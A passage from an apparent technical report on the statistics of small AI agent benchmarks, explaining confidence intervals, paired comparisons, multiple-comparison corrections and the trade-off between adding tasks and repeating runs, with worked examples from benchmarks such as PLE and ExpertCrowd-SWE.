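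With so little data, a Bayesian interval depends noticeably on its starting assumption, the prior. If an agent solves none of 20 tasks, a prior that makes all success rates equally likely gives an upper limit of 16.1%, the same as Wilson's. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives 11.7%. Brown and colleagues consider this limit too low, so for zero successes they replace it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 16.8% for n = 20.

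Smaller sets leave even more uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests whether language models can set up robot training, reports ten trials for each task and method. If all ten fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 28%. On FEABench Gold, the best agent of 2024 probably solved none of the 15 problems. Even if those problems were a random sample of simulation work, the agent's true success rate could have been as high as 20%.

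An agent that passes all 20 tasks has a Wilson interval from 84% to 100%, so it might still fail one job in six. It would have to pass 73 tasks without a failure to raise the lower limit to 95%. Most expert benchmarks have fewer tasks than that, so even a perfect score on them cannot establish 95% reliability.

### Scores with partial credit

Many engineering benchmarks use rubrics or measure how good a design is, so a task can score 35% or 80%. The pass/fail formula doesn't apply to such scores. What matters instead is how much the scores differ from task to task. If xᵢ is the score on task i and x̄ is the average, the spread s and the standard error are:

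s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1))

standard error = s/√n

Two agents with the same average can therefore have very different margins of error. Suppose both average 50% on 20 tasks. The first scores fairly close to 50% on every task, with a spread of 15 points, so its standard error is 3.4 points. The second scores 100% on ten tasks and 0% on the other ten, so its spread is 51 points and its standard error is 11.5 points, about the same as on a pass/fail benchmark.

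Scores between 0% and 100% cannot vary more than pass/fail scores with the same average. Miller points out that the pass/fail formula therefore tends to make the interval too wide when tasks give partial credit. Partial credit adds less precision if the grader gives many tasks 0%, as can happen when a single clash reduces a task's score to 0%, the rule in PLE's equipment hall.

The sample size n is still the number of tasks, not the number of rubric items. The 44 PLE tasks that engineers wrote alone have 941 rubric items, but 21 items about one drainage project provide much less evidence about performance on other projects than 21 separate tasks would. Counting every item as an independent result would make the standard error look almost five times smaller than the value the pass/fail formula gives for 44 tasks.

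An interval of x̄ plus or minus a multiple of the standard error can still extend below 0% or above 100%. For partial credit, Arawjo recommends a logit-transformed t-interval. This method replaces the average with its log-odds, ln(x̄/(1 − x̄)), which have no upper or lower limit. It calculates the interval on that scale and converts the ends back to percentages. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate, and is 2.09 for 20 tasks instead of 1.96.

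For an average score of 90% on 20 tasks with a standard deviation (s) of 25 points, a plain t-interval runs from 78% to 102%, while the transformed one runs from 71% to 97%. If every task has the same score, s is zero and the method cannot produce a useful interval. Arawjo's software, evalstats, switches to the Clopper–Pearson interval in such cases.

Arawjo tested the method on 14 distributions of scores, one of which gave zero on 70% of tasks, much like a benchmark with strict gates. Average coverage was 95.4% with 15 tasks and 95.1% with 100. The lowest coverage for any combination of distribution and number of tasks was 90.4%.

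### Why bootstrap intervals don't help

Many researchers use the bootstrap because it works for almost any kind of score and needs no formula. A program draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and takes their average. After repeating this thousands of times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The bootstrap can only draw scores that the agent has already produced. After 20 failures, every resample consists of 20 failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, just like the normal interval. With partial credit, a small sample may not include any of the rare very good or very bad results, and the bootstrap then assigns them zero probability. Drawing a million resamples instead of a thousand doesn't help, because the extra resamples add no information about tasks outside the sample.

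In Arawjo's simulations, the basic bootstrap was about as bad as the normal interval on pass/fail tasks. The table gives the average coverage of intervals that should reach 95%.

| Score and method | 15 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, normal | 69.1% | 91.3% |
| Pass/fail, bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| Pass/fail, Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Partial credit, bootstrap | 86.2% | 94.0% |
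| Partial credit, logit-transformed t | 95.4% | 95.1% |

Simulated scores might be harder for these methods than real ones, so Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large existing benchmarks and treated the full results as the truth. With 15 pass/fail tasks, bootstrap intervals contained the true pass rate 85.5% of the time and Wilson intervals 96.1%. The gap is smaller than in the simulations but still large, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 tasks. In separate simulations with 10 to 250 observations, Anglin also found that the basic bootstrap and the normal interval were the least accurate methods.

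A bootstrap may be the only practical choice for scores that have no simple formula. For these, Anglin proposes adding one or two artificial successes and the same number of artificial failures before resampling. This improves coverage for the same reason that Wilson's interval does.

The evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, so a pilot like Buildrix, with eight, would get no interval. Wilson's formula can still produce one. If an agent passes four of the eight tasks, the interval runs from 22% to 78%. That width accurately reflects how little eight tasks can show, but a plain list of the eight results would probably be more useful.

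### Errors that the interval leaves out

All these intervals assume that the tasks are independent random draws and that the grader is right. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark with 206 office tasks, states that its Wilson intervals treat the tasks as independent and do not establish that one model is better than another. Comparing two agents on the same tasks requires a paired test, and the interval usually needs to be wider when tasks share a project or a template.

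Benchmark builders often select tasks that current agents find hard. If an agent would pass 60% of ordinary jobs in a field but only 30% of the jobs selected this way, its score will settle around 30%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval around 30% and make it less likely to include 60%.

A faulty grader has the same effect. Suppose an agent does half of its tasks correctly, but the grader rejects one in ten of the correct deliverables. The expected score is then 45%. With 20 tasks, the margin around that score is about 20 points, so the interval includes the correct value of 50%. With 500 tasks, the interval runs from 41% to 49% and excludes 50%.

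Grading errors can also be far larger than sampling error. On ExtFoamBench, a grader that checked only the simulation workflow would have given EasyFoam a score of 72% (Wilson interval 63% to 80%) instead of 6%.

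## When can so few tasks show that one agent is better than another?

With 50 pass/fail tasks, a benchmark can usually detect a true difference of 15 to 20 points between two agents if both attempt the same tasks. If each agent attempted a different set of 50 tasks, the difference would have to be about 28 points. Leading agents are often much closer. The top two on PLE are 2.3 points apart, and confirming a gap that small would probably take several hundred more tasks. The more pairs of agents a leaderboard compares, the more gaps will look real by chance.

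### Why it helps to use the same tasks

If two agents attempt separate sets of tasks, the random errors in their scores are independent, so the variances add up. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When two agents are scored on separate tasks, the difference between their scores is less certain than either score. The top two models on OWE-Bench, for example, are 10.4 points apart, with margins of error of 8.4 and 7.7 points. If their scores came from separate tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be √(8.4² + 7.7²) = 11.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

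On shared tasks, as in OWE-Bench, part of the error is common to both agents. The formula for a paired comparison subtracts that part:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' scores across the tasks. An evaluator can account for it without calculating it separately by subtracting one agent's score from the other's on every task, then applying the usual standard error formula to those differences. When Cole and colleagues compared the OWE-Bench models task by task, the margin fell to 6.7 points. Getting the same margin with a separate set of tasks for each agent would have taken about 75 tasks per agent.

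Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends the paired method wherever practical. He also asks authors to publish the difference for each pair of models, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation. Readers can't work out the paired margin from two separate scores and error bars, so without these figures they must use the wider unpaired margin.

The gain from pairing depends on how far the same tasks are hard for both agents, as measured by the correlation between their scores. At a correlation of 0.5, with equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference between the agents. Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but his formula gives a half. If the correlation is zero, pairing gains nothing, and Bowyer and colleagues note that a negative correlation would increase the variance.

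Even leading agents can score very differently on the same tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks written by engineers, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the correlation between their task scores was only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they were at least 40 points apart. Pairing their scores by task reduced the margin of error on the 3.6-point gap from about 7.2 points to 5.5, so the true gap could still be zero.

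### Counting the tasks that only one agent solves

An exact test can compare two agents on pass/fail tasks without assuming a bell curve. It uses only the discordant tasks, which one agent solves and the other doesn't, because tasks that both pass or both fail can't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each discordant task is equally likely to favor either agent.

Suppose 10 of 50 tasks are discordant, and agent A solves nine of them. The probability of nine or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is (10 + 1)/1,024. A two-sided test doubles this to 22/1,024, or about 0.02, because agent B could equally have solved the nine. This is the p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the agents are equally good. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

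If A solves eight and B solves two, the p-value is 2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.11, so one task going the other way can make a significant result inconclusive.

With five discordant tasks, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06, so the exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six. The table shows the least uneven split that is significant, and the lead it would represent on a benchmark of 50 tasks.

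| Discordant tasks | Split needed | p-value | Lead on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None is enough | 0.06 for 5–0 | |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.03 | 12 points |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.01 | 16 points |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.02 | 16 points |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.04 | 18 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.04 | 20 points |
| 30 | 21–9 | 0.04 | 24 points |

To show that one agent is better on an eight-task benchmark like Buildrix, at least six tasks would have to be discordant (solved by only one of the two agents). With six or seven discordant tasks, the same agent would have to win them all. That could happen when a strong agent is compared with a very weak one, but it is unlikely with two good agents.

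The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. Arawjo recommends a variant called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This halves the p-value of a 5–0 split to 0.03, so five discordant tasks can be enough. In his simulations with equally good agents, the exact test gave a false positive 1.0% of the time and the mid-p test 1.9%, both well below the permitted 5%. When one agent was better, the mid-p test detected the difference 33% of the time and the exact test 28%. But the mid-p test's false-positive rate reached 7.7% in the worst simulated case, so the exact test is safer when a false claim would have serious consequences.

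Tasks with partial credit rarely produce a clear win or loss, so Vrdoljak and colleagues used a permutation test instead. If two agents are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of them got which score on a task. The researchers therefore randomly flipped the sign of each task's score difference, recomputed the average difference, and repeated this 20,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the actual average. For Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra, it was 0.20.

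### Putting an interval around the lead

A p-value doesn't measure how much better one agent is than another. Estimating that requires a confidence interval, and the normal-approximation interval has the same faults here as it does for a single score. For example, if two agents pass exactly the same tasks, every difference is zero, so the interval has zero width.

The Bonett–Price interval fixes this with a small adjustment. It adds one imaginary win for each agent, which also adds two tasks. If A alone solves b of n tasks and B alone solves c, the method uses:

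p_A = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p_B = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

interval = p_A − p_B ± 1.96 × √((p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²)/(n + 2))

Suppose two agents attempt the same 50 tasks, and 9 are solved only by the first agent and 1 only by the second. The first agent's observed lead is 16 points, with an interval from 3 to 28 points. If the split is 8–2 instead, the interval runs from −1 to 24 points, which includes zero. Even if the agents never disagree, the interval is ±5 points rather than zero width.

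Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for the same purpose. It assumes that each agent has a hidden score on every task and passes if that score is above zero. The two agents' scores can be correlated. A program draws 10,000 random combinations of two pass rates and a correlation, weights each by how well it fits the results, and reports the middle 95% of the weighted differences in pass rate.

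Arawjo compared the two methods on simulated benchmarks with 15 to 100 tasks.

| Measure | Bonett–Price | Bayesian paired method |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage (target 95%) | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage in any simulated case | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Differences found between equal agents | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences found | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Average width | 26.1 points | 26.7 points |
| Computing time | 0.067 ms | 5.3 ms |

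Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because its worst-case coverage is better and it produces fewer false positives. He also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 tasks. The difference in speed between the methods hardly matters when a single agent run can take an hour.

The case for Bonett–Price is fairly weak on these numbers. Both methods have false positive rates well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method finds more of the real differences. Arawjo simulated each case only 300 times, so a coverage of 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the gap between the two worst cases may be partly noise. The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one agent is better. Many readers want this probability and often mistake a p-value for it. Bonett–Price is still a sensible default because anyone can calculate it in a spreadsheet. Either method is much better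 than the bootstrap, whose intervals for paired pass/fail results covered the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 tasks.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

A benchmark team can estimate how large a gap its tasks could reveal before running any agents. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level when the observed lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because the observed lead varies around the true one, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher for the result to reach significance 80% of the time, the usual target for power. The smallest detectable difference is therefore about 2.80 standard errors.

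If two agents each attempt a separate set of 50 tasks and pass about half, each score has a standard error of 7.1 points. The standard error of the difference is 10 points, so the smallest detectable difference is 28 points. The next table shows how that minimum changes with the number of tasks and with pairing.

| Tasks per agent | Separate tasks | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | Same tasks, correlation 0.7 |
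|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points | 31 points | 24 points |
| 50 | 28 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| 85 | 21 points | 15 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 14 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points | 5 points |

At a pass rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.5 means about a quarter of the tasks are discordant. The table uses the normal approximation, but for 50 tasks the exact test gives nearly the same answer.

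Partial credit usually lowers these figures. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between two agents' task scores, and δ is the gap to be detected, the number of tasks needed is:

n = (2.80 × s/δ)²

As with the margin of error, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. His example contains the slip about pairing, so the correct figure is about 727, which is still far more than any benchmark of whole engineering jobs has.

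### The gap at the top of PLE

Claude Opus 5.5 leads PLE with 50.6%, and GPT-6 Astra follows with 48.3%. Han and colleagues don't report how much the gap between the two models varies from task to task, so estimating the uncertainty requires an assumption. If the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap over 85 tasks is 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +7 points.

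If the true gap is 2.3 points, a benchmark of this size would detect it only about 18% of the time. Even then, the result would overstate the gap, because an observed lead must exceed 4.3 points, nearly twice the true gap, to be significant. Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about 590 tasks. At PLE's average of $3,900 per task, the additional 505 would cost about $2 million.

The assumed standard deviation of 20 points may be too low. The confidence intervals for ExpertCrowd-SWE imply about 28 points for the same two models, and between 15 and 26 for seven other pairs. ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks are software changes, so the standard deviation for PLE could be different. At 28 points, the benchmark would need about 1,160 tasks.

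The table applies both values to some of the other gaps, using each model's best scaffold.

| Claude Opus 5.5 (50.6%) compared with | Gap | Tasks needed, s = 20 points | Tasks needed, s = 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (48.3%) | 2.3 points | 590 | 1,160 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (45.2%) | 5.4 points | 108 | 211 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (43.2%) | 7.4 points | 57 | 112 |
| Claude Fable 5 (34.9%) | 15.7 points | 13 | 25 |

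PLE's 85 tasks are plenty for the last comparison. They can also separate the leaders from Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 28.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 14.2%. Four other models scored below 7%. A company can clearly identify weak agents with PLE, but one choosing between the top two should probably decide on price, since GPT-6 Astra costs about half as much per task.

The 2.3-point gap also favours Claude Opus 5.5 because it uses that model's best score from seven scaffolds, while Han and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra only in Codex. Luck tends to inflate the highest of seven noisy scores. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48.8% across the seven scaffolds and scored 49.3% in Codex, where the gap is 1.0 point. Confirming a 1-point gap would take about 3,100 tasks, even with the smaller standard deviation.

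An inconclusive result on a small benchmark provides little evidence about whether a moderate difference exists, so these results don't show that the two models are equally good. The evidence from PLE is compatible with a lead of several points for Claude Opus 5.5, and the paired interval on ExpertCrowd-SWE extends to 9.7 points in its favour.

### How many tasks reproduce a larger benchmark's result?

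The calculations so far rely on formulas and assumed correlations. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) instead uses published task results from benchmarks that had already been run in full. Huang revealed the tasks gradually in random orders and checked how soon the partial results gave the same answer as the complete ones. The benchmarks were AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate apps; tau-bench, which simulates customer service; and two versions of SWE-bench.

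For each pair of agents, the complete results show whether A scored higher than B. At each stage of the replay, a program resamples the tasks included so far 200 times (500 for tau-bench) and calculates A's lead each time. It declares A better if A is ahead and at most 5% of the resamples give a different result, and it applies the same rule to B. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved. To declare either agent better, the program also needs tasks from every group in the benchmark, roughly in proportion to the groups' sizes. The groups are code repositories in SWE-bench, customer-service domains in tau-bench, and combinations of data split and difficulty in AppWorld.

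A share of the tasks counts as sufficient if it meets four targets. The program may wrongly favour A at most 5% of the time when A is not better in the full results, and wrongly reject A at most 5% of the time when A is better. At most 5% of cases may end in a conclusion without the required mix of tasks, and at most 25% of comparisons may stay unresolved. Huang tested shares in steps of five percentage points and repeated the replay for users who only care about leads of more than 5 or 10 points.

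| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Share needed for any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% (88 tasks) | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% (70 tasks) | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 78 | 90% (446 tasks) | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

The program needed such large shares of the SWE-bench tasks because it left too many comparisons unresolved, not because it reached wrong conclusions. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it already met its error targets but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. It needed 90% of the tasks to bring that figure below the 25% limit. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved with 95% of the tasks.

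Close scores explain part of this for SWE-bench Lite, where the required share drops sharply once small leads no longer matter. They don't explain the contrast between AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, because about 70% of pairs of agents in both have a gap of more than 10 points. Huang links the high share for SWE-bench Verified to differences between tasks and repositories. The rule about the mix of tasks probably matters a lot, since relaxing it by one task per repository on SWE-bench Lite made 75% of the tasks sufficient.

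The choice of statistical test mattered less. An exact test on the tasks that only one of the two agents solved, with the same rule about the mix, needed 25% of AppWorld, 35% of tau-bench and 95% of SWE-bench Verified. Running the cheapest tasks first worked much worse. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 12% of the budget, but it never contained the required mix and missed four of the five leads above 5 points.

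On AppWorld and tau-bench, 70 to 88 tasks settled most comparisons, which is encouraging for benchmarks the size of PLE. But a partial run shares its tasks with the full benchmark, so their results are more likely to agree than if the tasks were new. The tau-bench result also comes from only four agents. And most of the AppWorld pairs were far apart, so the study isn't evidence that 88 tasks could separate two close leaders.

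### Leaderboards with many agents

Comparing many agents on a leaderboard makes false results more likely. PLE's 14 models form 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, four or five pairs would appear to differ by chance. The 86 combinations of model and scaffold form 3,655 pairs, and if they were all equally good, about 183 pairs would appear to differ.

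The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five agents there are ten pairs, so each p-value has to be below 0.005. A 9–1 split, with a p-value of 0.02, is no longer significant. An agent that lost no discordant tasks would need to win at least nine, or at least twelve if there were 91 pairs.

Holm's method gives the same protection but can find more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of pairs. If that one passes, it divides by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on until one fails. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the interval for Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash implies a p-value of roughly 0.004. The seven models form 21 pairs, so the Bonferroni limit would be 0.0024, and the lead would not be significant. But 16 other pairs have larger or clearer gaps. If those pass first under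 Holm's method, the limit for this pair rises to 0.01, and the lead is significant.

Arawjo recommends two other methods. Shaffer's procedure works like Holm's but also uses the logical relations between comparisons. If three agents are not all equally good, at most one of the three pairs can be equal, so once one pair is found to differ, the other two need no further correction. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the tasks for all agents together to account for the way a few unusual tasks can affect many comparisons at once. He suggests Romano–Wolf for at least 30 tasks and Shaffer for fewer. Shaffer is also safer if any agent has fewer than five passes or fewer than five fails, which is common on hard benchmarks.

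Making fewer comparisons also helps. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested each model only against the leader, which took six tests instead of 21. A team that wants to know whether its new agent beats the old one needs only one test, provided it chooses that comparison before seeing the scores.

After the tests, a leaderboard has to show which positions are uncertain. Vrdoljak and colleagues sort their seven models into four tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share the first tier, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each have a tier to themselves, and the last three models share the fourth. Tiers work well there because the groups are clearly separated.

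Grouping models into tiers would not work on PLE. The top five models scored 50.6%, 48.3%, 45.2%, 43.2% and 42.6%. Neighbouring scores are too close to show which model is better, but the first model is 8 points ahead of the fifth. Any line between tiers would divide two models whose scores are too close to rank them, and a single tier would hide the gap between first and fifth.

Giving each model a range of possible ranks avoids this problem. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. To limit the chance of any false positive across all 91 comparisons, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens each interval. On PLE, with the assumed standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a difference grows from 4.3 to 7.5 points. Claude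 Opus 5.5 would then rank between first and fourth. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon would each rank between first and fifth, Claude Opus 5 between second and fifth, and Claude Fable 5 between sixth and eighth.

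## Do repeated runs make up for a shortage of tasks?

Repeated runs only partly make up for a shortage of tasks. They average out an agent's luck on the tasks it attempts, but they add no information about tasks outside the benchmark. With plausible numbers, running an agent on 20 tasks any number of times gives no more precision than running it once on 41 tasks. A few repeats are still worth paying for because runs cost much less than expert tasks, and they help more when the aim is to compare two similar agents.

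### Variation between tasks and between runs

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces how this happened in two runs where the model Qwen3-32B had to change part of the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments), then the wording diverged slightly. One run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Both runs used a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness from the model's choice of words, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences.

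Suppose an agent would pass task i in a share pᵢ of a very large number of runs. These shares differ because some tasks are harder than others, and σ_task is their standard deviation. On any one task, single runs vary around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and σ_run² is the average of that variance over all tasks. With n tasks and k runs of each, the average score has:

variance = σ_task²/n + σ_run²/(nk)

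Miller applies this split to language-model evaluations. More tasks shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second.

For pass/fail tasks with an overall success rate p, σ_task² and σ_run² add up to p(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and σ_task is 0.35, the total is 0.25, of which 0.35² = 0.1225 comes from differences between tasks and 0.1275 from noise between runs. The table shows the resulting standard errors.

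| Runs per task | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 points | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 9.1 points | 5.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 8.6 points | 5.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Unlimited | 7.8 points | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |

Running 20 tasks five times each takes as many runs as running 100 tasks once each, but the standard error is 8.6 points instead of 5.0.

With the assumed spread of 0.35, differences between tasks account for 49% of the total variance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this share by running two agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The share ranged from 30% to 77%, depending on the model and the difficulty level. With those shares and a success rate of 50%, the lowest possible standard error for 20 tasks would be between 6.2 and 9.8 points.

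### Tasks first, then runs

According to the formula, it is best to spread a fixed number of runs over as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend repeating tasks only after every available task has been used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested the same idea on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget to cover more questions before repeating any.

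An expert engineering benchmark has few tasks, so its builders have to choose between paying for more runs and building more tasks. Going from one run to five on 20 tasks takes 80 extra runs, or about $1,370 at the $17.18 per run of PLE's best configuration. Getting the same precision with one run per task would take 14 more tasks, which would cost about $55,000 at PLE's average price per task. Repeated runs are therefore much cheaper at first, although the team pays for them again with every agent it tests. Even unlimited runs on the 20 tasks would add no more precision than 21 extra tasks run once each.

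Some tasks need more repeats than others. If an agent always passes a task, a second run adds nothing, but results are very noisy on a task it passes half the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage method that runs every task a few times, then gives most of the remaining budget to the tasks with mixed results. Suppose ten of 20 tasks always have the same outcome and the agent passes each of the other ten half the time. Running every task five times leaves 3.5 points of run noise in the average. Running each predictable task once and each unpredictable task nine times also takes 100 runs, but leaves only 2.6 points. The real gain would be smaller because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which tasks are which. The method also doesn't reduce the variation between tasks.

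### Why stable averages do not show that there are enough tasks

Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on all 85 PLE tasks in each of seven scaffolds. Within a scaffold, the average score over all tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.8 points across the three runs. Scores on individual tasks varied much more. The best and worst of the three scores were 15.4 points apart on average, and at least 30 points apart in 105 of the 595 combinations of task and scaffold.

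The two results are consistent with each other. A typical range of 15.4 points over three runs implies a standard deviation of about 9 points per task. Averaging over 85 tasks divides that by √85, or 9.2, so the mean score has a standard deviation of about 1 point.

That 1 point measures only the noise between runs, because all three rounds used the same 85 tasks. If the engineers had written unusually easy tasks, the average would have been too high by about the same amount in every round. The tasks do vary in difficulty, since Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 0% on two of them in every run and averaged above 90% on seven. If the standard deviation across tasks is 35 points, the choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of 3.8 points. A second set of 85 tasks by similar authors could then easily produce an average 5 points higher or lower, however often the agent repeated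 the first set.

The same caution applies to estimates of how many runs an evaluation needs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Those runs can show that an agent has improved on these 500 tasks, but the calculation leaves out uncertainty about how it would do on other tasks. Scores would also vary much more on a small benchmark. With 20 equally noisy tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be 7.5 points instead of 1.5.

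Run noise is the only source of sampling error if the benchmark contains every task of interest. A company that wants to automate 20 specific recurring jobs can measure an agent's success rate on them as precisely as it likes by adding runs.

### Counting runs as if they were tasks

An evaluator should first average the runs for each task, then calculate the standard error from the n task averages. A common mistake is to treat every run as an independent task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct value was 7.3. Mustahsan and colleagues print the faulty formula, √(p(1 − p)/(nk)), in the same paper as the correct split. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the published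 intervals for Terminal-Bench because they include only the noise between runs.

In the pilot study of Buildrix, Jiang and colleagues tested six models at three reasoning levels, which gives up to 18 runs per task for each version of the task description. On seven tasks, they compared the engineer's original request with the structured version in 125 matched pairs of runs. The structured request did better in 93 pairs and the original in 12, with 20 ties. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a trillion times. But all the pairs on one task depend on the same two descriptions, so the study compares only seven rewritten requests.

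A sign test with the task as the unit treats each task as one coin toss. The p-value is 0.016 if all seven tasks improved, 0.125 if six did, and 0.45 if five did. At least five tasks must have had more rises than falls, because 12 lower and 20 unchanged pairs in total are too few for three tasks to have had at least as many falls as rises.

The sign test doesn't use the size of the change, which is the stronger evidence here. The mean score rose from 27 to 75. A 95% interval based on the seven task averages would include zero only if the standard deviation of the gains were more than about 52 points. That would require large losses on some tasks, which is unlikely because scores fell in only 12 of 125 pairs. The gain can also be explained by clearer requirements, since an LLM grader attributed 101 of the 120 failures on original requests to unclear requirements, and none of the failures on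 structured ones. The finding that structured requests help therefore still holds, although the gain on other engineering tasks could be much larger or smaller than 48 points.

The study's result on expert knowledge is much weaker. Engineers added advice, such as recommended procedures and common mistakes, to the structured requests for all eight tasks, and the success rate fell from 79% to 68%. A test that treats all 285 runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04, which suggests that the advice did harm. But the mean score fell on six tasks and rose on two, and the sign test for that split gives a p-value of about 0.29.

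One task, RC Model Selection, also accounts for six of the 16 successes lost overall. It involves choosing a simplified thermal model of a building, and successes fell from 12 to 6 out of 18 runs. Each task had advice from only one contributor, so the pilot tested eight sets of advice, some of which may have been poor. Jiang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The data show no sign of a large, consistent benefit from expert advice, but they don't establish that it is harmful.

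Repeated runs did show how the agent behaved on individual tasks. In 18 runs, it had an engineer's workflow for modelling a heat pump, and in 15 of those it followed the workflow step by step and got the engineer's own score of 94.4. In eleven runs, the agent examined the errors at each outdoor temperature, found an operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

### When repeats help more

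Repeated runs help more when comparing similar agents than when estimating one agent's score. A paired comparison cancels the task difficulty that both agents share, so the task term in the formula depends only on how much the gap between their true success rates varies from task to task. Both agents' run noise remains, and repeated runs reduce it.

The table shows the standard error of the difference on 20 tasks if both agents have a 50% success rate and a spread of 0.35.

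| Correlation between the agents' true success rates | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.7 points | 9.3 points | 7.8 points |
| 0.9 | 11.8 points | 6.1 points | 3.5 points |

At a correlation of 0.9, five runs cut the standard error almost in half. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on various benchmarks and found that run noise usually exceeded task noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison with one run per problem to be significant. Averaging over many runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. For two models trained from the same starting version, task noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of run noise.

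A team testing a small change to its own agent should therefore repeat its runs. The benefit is less certain for agents from different companies. The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE had a correlation of only 0.42, even with five runs per task, so much of the difference between them probably depended on which tasks the benchmark contained.

### How many runs a single task needs

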